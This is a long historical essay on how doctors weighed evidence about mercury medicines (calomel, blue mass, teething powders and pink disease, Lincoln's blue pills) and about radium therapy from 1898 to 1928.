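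Doctors also tended to apply the new standard only to their opponents. In 1860 the London physician S. O. Habershon argued that mercury could not control inflammation and often made it worse, citing cases, many of them of pneumonia, in which patients had recovered without it. An American who reviewed his book that year judged the argument "not proven". The reviewer pointed out that Habershon's patients had come half-starved from filthy lodgings into clean beds in a warm ward, with good food and experienced nurses, and that these changes could explain why they got better.

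The objection was good, but it applied equally to every hospital patient who had recovered on calomel. The reviewer still treated the older cases as the settled experience of the profession and thought the newcomer had to prove his case.

### The army order of May 1863

William Hammond became surgeon general of the US Army in 1862, during the Civil War. His order of 4 May 1863, printed as *Calomel and Tartar Emetic Stricken from the Supply Table of the Army*, removed both drugs from the army's list of supplied medicines. Tartar emetic was an antimony compound that caused vomiting. Hammond wrote that his inspectors had reported army surgeons giving calomel to excess, with "innumerable cases of profuse salivation" and a fair number of cases of mercurial gangrene, in which the flesh of the mouth and face died. He saw no other way to restrain the surgeons. He added that modern pathology, the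 study of what disease does to the organs, had shown mercury to be wrong for many of the diseases that doctors had once always treated with it. He also wrote that his records proved soldiers did as well without tartar emetic.

He published no figures for any of this.

In June 1863 the editor of the *Chicago Medical Journal* recalled, in *Editorial and Miscellaneous*, that a nurse named Yates had appealed to the public for rags to soak up the saliva of soldiers at Cairo, Illinois. The editor blamed much of this salivation on the standard textbooks, which recommended bleeding and mercury for nearly everything.

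The American Medical Association met in Chicago that month for the first time in three years. *The American Medical Association*, an account of the meeting, reports that a Dr Lawson moved that the association condemn the order, and that the members sent the question to a committee. *Third Day's Proceedings* (1863) records that Dr Cox, an army delegate, blamed incompetent surgeons, appointed by state governors, who treated the liver as "the pack-horse of the human system". Other members ridiculed the order, and the meeting resolved that the order would give a false impression of how far the army had abused calomel.

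*The Use of Calomel in the Army*, an editorial of September 1863, divided the profession into three camps. It described the "anti-mineral-poison doctors" as ecstatic because they took the change as a compliment to their wisdom. Conservatives who had trained long before saw it as a presumptuous attack on the experience of generations. A third group cared little for tradition or herbs and admired Hammond as a man of progress. The editor expected no sick soldier to suffer, because surgeons still had blue mass, corrosive sublimate and several other mercury preparations.

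Hammond's opponents thought this last fact made the order absurd. In July 1863 a Chicago journal asked in an *Editorial* what harm an inexperienced surgeon could do with calomel that he could not do equally well with blue mass. The question was fair, since blue mass also caused salivation and corrosive sublimate was far more poisonous. The *American Medical Times*, defending Hammond in *Calomel and Tartar Emetic in the Army* (1863), replied only that the other preparations were more elegant and more likely to do good without harm.

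The Chicago editor also demanded the numbers of salivations and gangrenes, and the hospitals and regiments where they had happened. Hammond instead sent eminent doctors a questionnaire on 12 June, more than five weeks after the order. It asked whether they thought the two drugs had done more harm than good, a question he had already declared beyond doubt.

A Detroit doctor who signed himself Z. P. raised the most important scientific objection, in a letter also headed *Calomel and Tartar Emetic in the Army*. He asked whether mercury had caused the gangrene. Thirty years earlier, at a military outpost, he had seen the same rotting of the cheeks in patients whose doctors blamed malaria. Doctors now call a disease of this kind noma. It mostly affects malnourished children and can occur without mercury. Many of Hammond's soldiers were weak from scurvy and fever, so some of the gangrene may well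 have had other causes. Z. P. weakened his case by claiming, with only his recollection as evidence, that huge doses of calomel had treated the condition very successfully.

The army's inspectors could have answered him by checking whether gangrene was rarer among equally sick soldiers who took no calomel.

In July the *Chicago Medical Journal* defended Hammond in a second *Editorial and Miscellaneous*, arguing that the surgeon general had the official reports and that honourable doctors should accept his word until someone produced equally good evidence against it. The editor was more persuasive in explaining why Hammond had not dismissed the bad surgeons. Each dismissal would need a court-martial, and the accused could easily show that he had given ordinary doses for an ordinary length of time, as his textbook advised. Much of the harm therefore came from doctors who were following accepted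 practice. The editor also admitted that many of them, like card players who play trumps when in doubt, gave calomel when they were unsure what was wrong.

### Hammond's dismissal

Hammond lost his post in 1864, after a court-martial on charges that had nothing to do with calomel. House Divided, a history site at Dickinson College, records that he owed his appointment to intensive lobbying by the US Sanitary Commission, a civilian relief organisation, and that he had annoyed many doctors by making the army's medical examinations harder. The Cleveland Civil War Roundtable's *The Medical "Rebellion" within the Union Army* describes the calomel order as an opportunity for Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, who already despised him. Phillips's *Calomel Through the Career of William A. Hammond* (2026) explains that Stanton had accepted Hammond only because the medical profession backed him,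 and that Hammond lost that support because of the order. Hammond's successor, Joseph Barnes, had been Stanton's personal doctor.

The calomel ban therefore does not fully explain why the army dismissed Hammond, though it probably left him without allies when a powerful superior acted against him. Phillips adds that calomel was back on the supply table in 1864. The ban may have had little effect even while it lasted. Supporters of calomel boasted in 1863 that two large divisions of the army had enough to last two years. The interruption was too short and incomplete for anyone to learn much about the drug from it.

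### The defence of calomel

The southern and western doctors who defended calomel had treated fevers that its critics had rarely seen. S. S. Satchwell, who had practised in eastern North Carolina for twenty years, complained in 1872 that northern professors who had never treated a case of malaria were teaching southern students that giving calomel was ignorant. He also pointed out that the European critics worked mainly in hospitals, where patients arrived after the acute stage had passed. A treatment that was useless by then might have helped earlier. This was a reasonable warning against applying results from one group of patients to a very different one.

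Satchwell also saw flaws in other people's evidence. The London physician Robert Todd gave some pneumonia patients half an ounce of brandy every hour, and they recovered. Satchwell asked, "have they not recovered after the worst treatment ever invented?" When a colleague credited food with curing pneumonia, Satchwell answered that patients regained their appetite because they were getting better. He did not apply either argument to calomel or bleeding, for which he relied on a long line of authorities beginning with Hippocrates.

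Satchwell explained the decline of bleeding by saying that diseases had changed their type, and that fevers, once vigorous enough to need strong treatment, were now mostly weak. Diseases do vary between places and periods, but Satchwell gave no independent test of a disease's type. A doctor who judges the type partly by whether a patient seems to need bleeding can explain any result this way.

The southern experience was also weak evidence because doctors commonly gave quinine after calomel. A Dr Wanzer reported on fevers in Chicago in the same July 1863 journal that carried the attack on Hammond's questionnaire. He called mercury indispensable at the start of a fever, followed by "anti-periodics", drugs such as quinine that stopped the fever from returning. He said that recoveries were generally rapid and complete, but the quinine alone could have produced them.

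Yandell offered a more careful defence in 1872. He conceded that no drug in history had been abused more, that experience had shown salivation was not a cure, and that doctors had rightly stopped giving calomel for pneumonia and rheumatism. Quinine had replaced it in malarial fevers. He warned that salivation could kill or disfigure children who had finished their first teething, and told doctors always to return and check that the drug had moved the bowels.

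But Yandell still thought calomel indispensable in all but the mildest cases of cholera. He said he had never seen a patient die after calomel had restored the flow of what looked like bile. His reasoning has the same flaw as the old argument from salivation. Cholera causes pale, watery stools, and normal colour returns as the patient recovers, so he was counting people who were already getting better.

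Yandell also thought that patients who escaped salivation came to no serious harm, and he dismissed the suspicion that mercury could poison people unnoticed and cause symptoms years later. Some of the popular stories about mercury in the bones were probably wrong, since syphilis itself damages bone. But Yandell's confidence went well beyond his evidence. He could not detect slow damage to the kidneys or nerves in patients whose mouths were healthy, and he had no reason to connect such damage with calomel if it appeared later.

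### Decline without a decisive trial

The *American Medical Times* said in 1863 that calomel had gone from one of the most used drugs to a "very subordinate position" within twenty years. Worthington Hooker, a Connecticut physician, had described how doctors gave up mercury one disease at a time in his prize essay of 1857, which *Book Notices* (1858) quotes at length. Doctors had hoped to drive out a fever by using mercury to cause a different one, but this failed so often, and sometimes so disastrously, that they abandoned it. They also stopped using mercury for scarlet fever and as an everyday purge. Hooker called these limits some of the century's most valuable gains in treatment, more valuable than any of its new drugs.

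He credited them to the profession's accumulated experience. But doctors had also adopted calomel on the basis of experience, so something else must have changed. Several pressures worked against the drug without anyone having to measure how many people it had killed. Patients feared the hideous salivation it caused, and by the 1850s those who objected could easily find a herbalist or a homeopath. Doctors also had a better drug for malaria in quinine. The idea that many illnesses end by themselves made it respectable to do less, and doctors who did less could see that most of their patients recovered anyway.

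Doctors gave up calomel in this piecemeal way, so they never reached a general verdict on it. Hooker still valued calomel mixed with antimony and opium for inflammation, and thought very large doses might occasionally be proper. An August 1863 editorial, *Calomel and Tartar Emetic as Remedial Agents*, welcomed Hammond's halt to the abuse in the army, but predicted that the profession would agree unanimously that these or similar drugs were indispensable.

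Doctors also kept calomel in use by reducing the dose. Yandell observed that a few grains purged a patient as well as many times that amount, because so little of it dissolved. Smaller doses caused fewer sore mouths, which had been the most visible sign of harm, and the drug came to look like a mild and reliable laxative. In 1887 a short note, *Antiquity of Mercury*, said that calomel had kept its place since the seventeenth century and still ranked among the first drugs. The note gives no figures, but the claim is believable because doctors still gave mercury for syphilis and parents bought calomel in teething powders. Yandell, though very wary of giving calomel to older children, had called it "preeminently the medicine for infants".

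## Later evidence on mercury: pink disease and Lincoln's pills

Parents went on giving calomel to infants for some eighty years after Yandell recommended it in 1872. Some doctors had objected much earlier. Carson wrote from Birmingham in 1800, in *Dr. Carson, on the Use of Calomel*, that he was certain its misuse had killed many children he had seen. He thought a single purge was safe, but that repeated doses entered the body. He said people gave calomel so freely because it tasted pleasant when mixed with sugar and any mother or nurse could administer it.

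Infants also often lacked salivation, the usual warning sign of an overdose. In 1847 Beck observed in *On the Effects of Mercury on the Young Subject* that young children salivated less readily on mercury than adults did. A doctor who relied on this sign could therefore keep dosing a small child for too long.

Many infants took calomel in teething powders sold to frightened parents. Australian Pharmacist's *Infant soothing powders*, a short history of the trade, cites a booklet for mothers in which John Steedman and Company ranked teething among the "most perilous transitions". Manufacturers did not have to list their ingredients. Teething pain comes and goes on its own, so parents who gave a powder on a bad night would often see the baby improve. They had little reason to suspect the powder if the baby fell ill weeks later.

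### Pink disease

Pink disease, or acrodynia (Greek for painful extremities), mostly affected children between six months and two years old. The *Interim Report on the Pink Disease Survey*, from Britain's College of General Practitioners, includes a description by Professor A. V. Neale of Bristol. The disease often began with a slight fever and a cold or an upset stomach. The child then became miserable, ate little, slept badly and hid from the light. The thigh and buttock muscles wasted. The child sweated heavily, and the hands and feet turned pink as far as the wrists and ankles and later peeled. Recovery took from a few weeks to several months.

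*Mercury was considered a cure* (Kang and Pedersen, 2017) describes a baby who fell ill in 1921 and itched so badly that she tore her skin open. Her mother said people would have thought an adult insane for sitting up in bed and hitting her own head as the baby did.

Doctors blamed pink disease on arsenic, ergot (a poisonous fungus that grows on grain), allergies and viruses. Infection was a sensible guess, because the illness often started like an infection and sometimes appeared in small outbreaks. The College's survey forms also asked how long each child had been breastfed or bottle-fed, so the organisers had not ruled out diet.

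In March 1955 Iain Macleod, the minister of health, told Parliament that in 1952 and 1953 doctors had certified 64 children under five as dying of pink disease and four as dying of mercury poisoning (Hansard, 1955). Two certificates mentioned both. If most of the 64 diagnoses were right, mercury had killed many more children than were officially recorded as dying of mercury poisoning.

A family doctor had little chance of finding the cause alone. The College asked its members in Britain and Ireland how many cases they had seen in the previous two years, and 930 doctors reported 189 cases. At that rate, a typical doctor would see one case in about ten years. The true rate may be even lower, since two-thirds of the members did not reply and those who had seen a case had more reason to reply. The cases were also unevenly spread, with 32 reported by 37 doctors in north-east England and only 15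 by 122 doctors in the south-east.

### Mercury in the urine

In 1948 Josef Warkany and Donald Hubbard in Cincinnati, and Fanconi and Botezn in Switzerland, linked pink disease to high levels of mercury in children's blood and urine. An Australian doctor named Swift had published the first full description of the disease thirty-four years earlier, in 1914, according to Magill's *Mercury Poisoning in Children*, a 1975 report from Belfast.

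A urine test did not depend on a parent's memory or an honest label, but it showed only that a sick child had absorbed mercury. Calomel was so common that many healthy children must have absorbed some too. A high mercury level could easily mislead a doctor. One of Magill's patients, a ten-month-old boy with fever and vomiting, had a blood mercury level almost three times that of her other patient, who had classic pink disease. A local healer had supplied a mercury ointment for the boy's eczema, but Magill concluded that a severe herpes infection was the more likely cause of his symptoms.

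Warkany and Hubbard later described 68 infants and children in Ohio with mercury poisoning. They had taken calomel for teething, constipation or worms, or had mercury ointment put on nappy rash. According to a summary of the cases in *Abraham Lincoln's Blue Pills* (Hirschhorn, Feldman and Greaves, 2001), about two-thirds of the children became irritable, anxious or hostile, and about a quarter had tremors or twitching muscles. Only 21 per cent had salivation and inflamed gums.

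Yandell had believed that patients who did not salivate came to no serious harm. A doctor who relied on that rule would have missed about four in five of these children.

### Objections and delay

Macleod told Parliament that doctors had not clearly established how far mercury and pink disease were connected. He said many cases had no demonstrable link with mercury, and the great majority of children who took it showed no sign of the disease. He acknowledged that a few infants might be exceptionally sensitive to mercury.

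Most children dosed with mercury stayed well, but this is weak evidence that mercury didn't cause pink disease. Penicillin causes allergic reactions even though most people can take it without having one. eMedicine, an online medical reference, estimates that pink disease affected as many as 1 in 500 children exposed to mercury, which would leave at least 499 in 500 unaffected. This figure is best treated as a rough guess, because a proper calculation would require counting the children who took mercury and stayed well, which is much harder than counting the sick. Left Brain Right Brain's *Ancestry of pink disease (infantile acrodynia) identified as a risk factor* (2011), a blog post that repeats the estimate for teething powders, points out that some parents used more powder than others or used it for longer, so the risk to a heavily dosed child may have been much higher than 1 in 500.

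The cases with no known exposure were a better objection. Some of them may have been other illnesses, and parents could easily give mercury without knowing it. In Hansard's *teething powders*, an MP complained that powders containing mercury were on sale across the country and that the printed analysis didn't mention it. When he asked for publicity about the danger, a junior health minister replied that hospitals were already making inquiries and that there was "not yet definite evidence" to justify publicity.

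The main British manufacturer acted before the government did. Late in 1953 a coroner's jury found that a baby had died of mercury poisoning after an accidental overdose of teething powder. Steedman's then decided to stop selling powders containing calomel (Hansard, 1953). In January 1954 the home secretary said that he had no power to ban calomel from teething powders, and that the only known wholesale maker of the powders no longer used it (Hansard, 1954). Pharmacists who mixed their own powders were advised to use another laxative, but did not have to.

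In May the Poisons Board, which advised the government, recommended against controlling the sale of calomel. The home secretary refused to give the board's reasons because its proceedings were confidential. By June the health ministry had issued no public warning, although it had sent women's magazines notes about the possible harm of repeated doses. In March 1955 a minister was still considering whether child welfare clinics should stop supplying mercury preparations.

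The ministers had some reason to be cautious about calling mercury the cause of pink disease, but less reason to delay a warning. Teething powders treated a complaint that passes by itself, so their benefit was too small to justify even a small chance of killing a baby.

### The fall in cases

Magill writes that after the powders were gone there was a "dramatic decline" in reported pink disease, and that doctors published very few cases over the next twenty years. Such a decline would follow if the powders had caused most cases.

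The College's survey offers a little supporting evidence. In the south-west of England, 97 doctors reported 12 cases over two years, about six a year. Another part of the survey asked 94 doctors in the same region to record new cases from May 1955, and they had reported none when the interim report went to press. They might well have reported a few if nothing had changed. However, they also reported no healthy children who had taken mercury, even though clinics had still been supplying it that March, so some of the doctors may not have filled in their forms.

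A comparison of the years before and after a withdrawal has no control group, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The 1948 papers may have persuaded some doctors and parents to give up mercury before Steedman's did, which makes it hard to say exactly when the "after" period began. Diagnosis may also have changed, because doctors who believed that mercury caused pink disease might have given a different name to the same symptoms in a child who had not taken any. The College had planned to establish the date when makers withdrew the powders and then count cases again, but this would not have removed either problem.

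The case against mercury is much stronger because pink disease came back when children were exposed to mercury in other ways. *Mercury in House Paint as a Cause of Acrodynia* (Hirschman, Feingold and Boylen, 1995, a reprint of an older paper) traced the disease to mercury in paint. Magill's patient with classic pink disease was a twenty-month-old boy who fell ill in 1973. To treat his eczema, his mother had bought a belt of damp lint from a local healer and left it around his waist for a month. His symptoms began about a week after it came off. Magill asked her to buy another belt, opened it and found metallic mercury inside. *Five Hundred Years of Mercury Exposure and Adaptation* describes an outbreak among Argentine babies whose nappies had been treated with a mercury fungicide. A change in diagnosis or feeding habits would not explain why the disease kept reappearing after exposure to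 mercury.

Exposure to mercury does not fully explain pink disease, since doctors did not find the disease in the Japanese epidemics of mercury poisoning. The form of mercury, the child's age and individual sensitivity may all matter. Magill also cites a controlled trial in Australia in which a drug meant to remove mercury from the body did not help infants with pink disease. That result is weak evidence about the cause, because the drug did not increase the amount of mercury the infants excreted.

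Pink disease may also have had effects in adulthood, though the evidence is thin. Young's syndrome combines male infertility with chronic infections of the lungs and sinuses. *Was Young's syndrome caused by exposure to mercury in childhood?* describes 274 London men who had surgery for blocked sperm ducts. Of the 146 men with the type of blockage typical of the syndrome, 11 had definitely had pink disease, compared with none of the other 128. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't explain the blockage in the other 135 men. In 2025 Brown, Hendley and Ahmad reported on a man in his seventies in *Mercury exposure, pink disease and Young's syndrome*. His mother had rubbed teething powder on his gums for twelve weeks, and he developed pink disease as a child. He later proved infertile and had damaged airways, but they could not determine whether mercury caused these later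 problems.

### The remade blue pill

Blue mass was harder to assess than calomel because the amount of metallic mercury a patient absorbed depended on how finely the druggist had ground it. Hirschhorn and colleagues had two pharmacists at the University of Minnesota make some from an 1879 recipe. The pharmacists ground mercury with liquorice root, rose-water, honey, sugar and rose petals in a mortar, then rolled the mass into grey pills the size of peppercorns, each containing about 65 milligrams of mercury.

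A chemist imitated a stomach by crushing two of the pills in sealed bottles with 250 millilitres of slightly acidic liquid at body temperature. The mercury vapour above the liquid exceeded his instrument's range, at more than forty times the American workplace limit. He then filtered the liquid through pores small enough to pass only what the intestine could absorb. The filtered liquid contained 750 micrograms of mercury per litre.

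The study used an American safety limit of 21 micrograms of mercury a day for an adult. A quarter of a litre of the filtered liquid would contain about 190 micrograms, or nine times that limit. The study also reports that the usual two or three pills a day contained nearly 9,000 times the limit, but says this comparison applies only if the patient absorbed all of the mercury, which nobody would.

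The vapour reading is less informative than it seems, because a drop of ordinary liquid mercury in a warm sealed bottle would also have exceeded the instrument's range, and a patient does not breathe the air in a sealed bottle. The filter test is more useful, but mercury that can pass through a filter will not necessarily pass through the gut wall.

The Royal Society of Chemistry's *UK lab reveals shocking mercury level in Lincoln's blue pills* reports that a pill from a Victorian medicine chest in Devon tested at 33.6 per cent mercury, close to what the old recipes specify. In the same announcement, the toxicologist John Hoskins says that the gut absorbs less than 0.01 per cent of swallowed liquid mercury in animals. If the same were true of blue mass, a person who took three of the Minnesota pills would absorb under 20 micrograms of mercury, just inside the safety limit.

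The true figure was probably higher, at least for some patients. Grinding made the mercury easier to absorb, and people who took blue mass did get sore gums and salivate, which only happens after absorbing a fair amount. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that regular use of the pills could poison someone, but it cannot show how much mercury any particular patient absorbed.

### Lincoln's temper

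Hirschhorn and colleagues used these results to support a theory about Abraham Lincoln. His friends knew that he took blue pills for melancholy, which doctors often blamed on a blocked liver. Mercury turned patients' stools green by killing or slowing the gut bacteria that normally turn green bile brown, and doctors took the color as proof that the mercury had released bile.

The theory is that the pills poisoned Lincoln during the 1850s and that he recovered after giving them up. People who knew him in those years described rages, sleeplessness and long spells of gloom. During a debate in 1858 he seized a former congressman by the collar and shook him until his teeth chattered. John Todd Stuart, a former law partner, recalled that Lincoln stopped taking the pills about five months into his presidency because they made him "cross". John Nicolay, Lincoln's secretary throughout the war, said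 he never saw Lincoln behave violently. Irritability and depression are common signs of mercury poisoning and can fade when a person stops taking it.

All of this fits the theory, but most of it also fits other explanations. Lincoln had suffered from severe melancholy since at least 1841, and if he took mercury to treat it, the melancholy isn't evidence that the mercury was harming him. The dates are also uncertain. Stuart said he had recommended the pills just before the inauguration, which would be too late to explain a rage in 1858. Hirschhorn and colleagues argue that Lincoln must have started earlier, because two other friends who had noticed him taking the pills saw little of him after 1858.

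They do not know how many pills Lincoln took, or when. A Springfield drugstore's records list 245 purchases by the Lincolns between 1849 and 1861, including four of calomel but none of blue mass, although other customers bought it there. Lincoln may have got it elsewhere. In April 1861 another Springfield druggist sent him six boxes of pills, but the letter does not identify them.

Lincoln's improvement in the White House is also before-and-after evidence, but it is far weaker than the fall in pink disease. It concerns one man, whose work, company and responsibilities all changed within months of his giving up the pills. The two periods were also described mostly by different people. Hirschhorn and colleagues know of only one witness who reported on both, Lincoln's friend and bodyguard Ward Lamon. Some of the later evidence also counts against an improvement. An official who watched Lincoln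 write a letter in February 1863, well over a year after he is supposed to have stopped taking the pills, noted that his hand trembled as never before.

The Royal Society of Chemistry's announcement is less careful. It suggests that mercury may explain Lincoln's rages at White House staff, while Hirschhorn and colleagues rely on his having been unusually calm there. The University of Washington's *Abraham Lincoln and His Little Blue Pills* describes poisoning as likely but notes that nobody knows how much mercury he took or absorbed. Calling it likely seems too confident, because although mercury may have worsened his temper, no measurement from his body supports the idea.

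Lincoln's hair might have supplied a record of his mercury exposure in the 1850s, since growing hair takes up mercury from the blood. But the known sample is said to come from his autopsy in 1865, two months after he had cut his hair very short, so it would contain no record of that decade.

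## Radium as a medicine and a consumer product, 1898 to 1928

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in Paris in December 1898, and doctors began using it while parents were still buying calomel for teething babies. Radium is a radioactive metal. Its atoms break up on their own and give off rays that can kill living cells. *The hazy dawn of brachytherapy* (Dutreix, Tubiana and Pierquin, 1998) notes that Pierre was one of the first people to look for this biological effect and demonstrate it.

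The physicist Henri Becquerel accidentally burned himself by carrying a tube of radium in his waistcoat pocket. The burn appeared on the skin underneath about two weeks later. According to *Abstracts of Selected Articles on Radium and Radium Therapy* (1922), a book of summaries that the United States Radium Corporation published for doctors, the burn gave Pierre Curie the idea of using radium as a treatment. In 1901 Curie offered some radium to a Dr Danlos at the St Louis Hospital in Paris. Danlos may not have been the first to try the treatment. *Priority for radium therapy of benign conditions and cancer* (Mould, 2007) describes rival claims from Germany and the United States.

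Doctors treated tumours by placing sealed tubes or needles of radium against or inside the growth and taking them out hours later. The treatment can work because many cancer cells are easier to kill than healthy ones. Janeway and Ewing, cited in the 1922 book, found that cancer cells were killed by a quarter of the dose that destroyed normal ones. The surgeon C. H. Frazier left 85 milligrams of radium for fifteen hours in a brain tumour that he could not remove. The patient had been in a stupor and seemed to have only days or weeks to live, but was walking four months later and still alive after six years.

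Other doctors had less success. R. H. Boggs estimated in 1920 that radium cleared about a third of inoperable cancers of the womb, but many came back within two or three years. In Spain, L. Barajas reported no complete cures in 58 cases of throat tumours. Even so, doctors had good reason to believe radium shrank tumours, because a large malignant growth rarely disappears by itself.

### From killing cells to stimulating them

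Many doctors then argued that if a large dose of radiation destroyed tissue, a small dose would stimulate it. On this theory, they gave patients tiny amounts of radium or radon, the radioactive gas that radium gives off, by mouth or injection. They called the gas "emanation", and the practice became known as mild radium therapy.

Some experiments seemed to support the theory. In 1921 Russ, Chambers and Scott reported exposing rats to X-rays every day for weeks. Long exposures slowed growth, but very short ones made the rats gain weight faster than unexposed rats. Tumours also grew more slowly in rats given short exposures beforehand. But when the researchers aimed small doses directly at tumours, the tumours grew faster. Stimulating cells could therefore harm a patient, depending on which cells responded.

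The rats' exposure also ended when someone switched off the machine, whereas people who took radium went on being exposed to radiation from the radium in their bodies. In one microgram (a millionth of a gram) of radium, about 37,000 atoms break up every second, an activity of about one microcurie. If that microgram stayed in the body, it would release about 3.2 billion alpha particles a day. It would hardly weaken during the patient's life, because half of any quantity of radium takes about 1,600 years to decay.

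Alpha particles carry most of radium's energy, but they travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through flesh. The wall of a sealed tube stops them, so they played no part in treating tumours. Radium dissolved in the body releases them beside living cells. Chambers and Russ had found that alpha rays destroyed human red blood cells much more easily than radium's other rays did. The success against tumours was therefore very little evidence of what a radium tonic would do.

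Marie Curie was more cautious about radium than many doctors. When a reporter asked her in 1903 whether it could cure or prevent disease, she said she did not know, and added, "I am not aware that anything in that direction has been actually demonstrated" (Daugherty, *Radium*, 2025).

### Radon in the springs

Supporters of mild radium therapy found another argument in famous health springs. In 1903 the physicist J. J. Thomson reported that well water was radioactive. *Radioactive Curative Devices and Spas* (Frame, 1989) explains that other scientists then found radon in many of the springs that sick people had visited for centuries. They concluded that radon made the waters work. Bertram Boltwood, a radiochemist at Yale, wrote that radioactivity carried electrical energy deep into the body, roused the organs and drove out waste, an explanation much like the older theory of mercury.

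The argument assumed that the springs cured people, which nobody had tested. Visitors also had warm baths, rest and a change of diet, and many would have improved at home. Thomson had also found radioactivity in ordinary wells, so it could not by itself explain why one spring had a better reputation than another. Around 1910 the surgeon general, George Torney, recommended the springs at Hot Springs, Arkansas, for a list of complaints that included gout, chronic diarrhoea and "metallic" poisoning. A patient who went there to recover from mercury poisoning might well get better because he had stopped taking mercury.

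Radon escapes easily from water, and half of it decays in about four days, so water bottled at a spring had lost most of its radon by the time it reached a distant customer. Manufacturers therefore sold devices that added fresh radon to tap water at home.

### What doctors gave and what they measured

H. O. Sterns, a physicist at the Mayo Clinic, summarised the usual doses in 1920. A patient might drink 1 to 10 micrograms of radium three or more times a day, or water containing 2 to 20 microcuries of radon a day. Others had injections near a painful joint, bathed in radioactive water, or sat for two hours a day in a room filled with radon. Doctors recommended these treatments for arthritis, gout, neuralgia, sciatica, lumbago and the stabbing pains of late syphilis. Sterns thought the relief of pain was well established but said cures appeared to be lacking.

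He also warned doctors that radon water and radium solution were not equivalent. The body lost radon very quickly, while much of the radium in a solution took several months to leave. He presented this as a reason to prefer radium, because it kept the body radioactive for longer, but longer exposure is also a reason for worry if the radiation does any damage.

C. Everett Field, a New York physician, was one of the treatment's most active supporters. By 1921 he said he had given more than 7,000 intravenous injections of radium since 1913, and that red blood cell counts had risen markedly after all but one. This record is not believable, because doctors counted red cells by eye under a microscope, from a tiny sample of blood, and counting errors alone should have produced more than one apparent fall. Francis Carter Wood, who directed a cancer research institute, reportedly said that radium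 did not raise the count and, if anything, killed red cells.

Even a real rise would have been only a surrogate sign, like the salivation that mercury caused.

Field also claimed that radium lowered blood pressure. In 1916 he described 135 patients whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) averaged 190 before treatment and fell by an average of 40. The summary of his results mentions no control group. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so if a doctor selects a man whose pressure averages 170 on a day when it reads 190, later readings will average 20 points lower even if the treatment does nothing. Field also gave some patients a diet and other rules of hygiene. He wrote that success required patience and real radium, "with or without a portion of psychology".

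Field said in 1916 that three-quarters of his cases had kept their improvement for six to twelve months without further treatment. He gave the same proportion and period in 1920, although he had treated many more people by then, so the later figure was probably an impression rather than a fresh count.

His patients often felt so much better within five days that they wanted to stop. He persuaded them to continue for at least twelve weeks because he believed lasting benefit took longer. A twelve-week course consisted of one injection of 25 micrograms and regular drinks of two micrograms each, and totaled about 81 micrograms.

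In 1915 Samuel Delano of Boston published a set of cases with a wider range of results. A woman of seventy with kidney disease took about 190 micrograms over three months, and her swelling went down and her appetite returned. She had convulsions a couple of months after stopping, and Delano credited her second recovery to more radium. He wrote that a physician's wife with arthritis took 24 micrograms "without admitting benefit", which suggests he thought she had benefited. Delano lost touch with at least two of the patients who seemed to improve, including a twelve-year-old boy with diabetes, so he could not have learned of any later harm to them.

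Chace and Fine ran a better test in 1914. European researchers had claimed that radon removed uric acid, which causes gout, from the blood. Chace and Fine measured uric acid in twenty patients with gout or arthritis. Thirteen breathed radon for an hour or two at a time over one or two months, two drank radioactive water, and five had injections of radium. Blood uric acid did not change in any patient. Only two patients, both given injections, seemed to feel better. Chace and Fine suggested treating people for longer before judging the clinical results, which was reasonable if radium was safe but would also have increased the dose.

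Field wrote in 1920 that radium had no toxic effects and that the body accepted it as harmoniously as a plant accepts sunlight. The 1922 book that reprinted his claim also contained evidence against it. Theis and Bagg had given a dog four injections of a short-lived radioactive substance produced when radon decays. The first and largest caused only mild symptoms, but the fourth, about two-thirds as large, made the dog vomit and refuse most of its food for several days. The radioactivity from each injection faded within hours, so the dog had apparently not recovered from the damage done by the earlier ones. The doses were thousands of times stronger than a patient's, but the results suggested that harm from repeated exposures could add up.

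The last four pages of the book covered dangers and injuries. In 1921 the French doctor Bordier described severe anaemia in a nurse, an attendant and a laboratory boy who had worked with radium. Their red-cell counts had fallen to between about 530,000 and 1.1 million per cubic millimetre, when four or five million is normal. Bordier warned that the damage came on without pain or burns. Field could have replied that these people had been exposed to much stronger sources than his patients, but he would still have needed to follow his patients for years to know whether smaller doses did the same thing slowly. The Hygienic Gazette's *The Dangers in Radium* had said in 1910 that radium was useful in very few conditions and that its dangers were grave and generally irreparable.

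### The American Medical Association sets a minimum

In 1915 the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which reviewed commercial medicines, accepted a drink called Standard Radium Solution. Each small bottle contained two micrograms of radium, and the maker recommended one to three bottles a day. *Standard Radium Solution for Drinking (ca. 1915-1925)*, from the radiation museum at Oak Ridge Associated Universities, quotes the Council as saying that it had relied largely on the manufacturer's evidence. The Council also told doctors that accepting a product did not necessarily mean recommending it.

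In 1916 the Council turned to devices that added radon to water. Many were very weak, and the Council wanted to protect patients from paying for a treatment that did nothing. Experts on radium therapy believed that very small amounts had no value, so the Council decided to reject any device that produced less than 2 microcuries of radon in 24 hours. It also rejected any radium solution that supplied less than 2 micrograms of radium a day.

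The effect is clear in its ruling on the Radio-Rem, a set of bottles containing radium-bearing clay. The figures come from ORAU's *The Radio-Rem Emanator (ca. 1920)*.

| Radio-Rem model | Price | Radon output claimed (microcuries) | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $15 | 0.07 | Rejected |
| No. 2 | $25 | 0.37 | Rejected |
| No. 3 | $45 | 0.74 | Rejected |
| No. 4 | $90 | 1.8 | Accepted, though just under the minimum |
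| No. 5 | $150 | 3.7 | Accepted |

A buyer who wanted an approved model therefore had to pay at least $90 and take one of the two highest doses. The Council also had someone check that no radium dissolved in the water. That was a useful test of the device, but it could not show whether drinking the water helped or harmed anyone.

The National Radium Emanator exceeded the minimum by much more. It was a wooden cabinet in which air carried radon from a radium solution into a bottle of drinking water. The device was advertised as accepted by the AMA and as meeting the association's "standard requirements as to dosage", which made the Council's minimum a selling point, but the advertisements left out the Council's warning about what acceptance meant. According to ORAU's *The National Radium Emanator (ca. 1923-1930)*, even the weakest model added about 18 microcuries of radon to a litre of water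 each day, nine times the minimum. The strongest model had four times that rating.

The company's first president, Francis Glazebrook, was a physician who had served on his local board of health. In 1922 he wrote that radium was the one hope of the future and that the fountain of youth was within everyone's reach. ORAU concludes that he sincerely believed in the treatment, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

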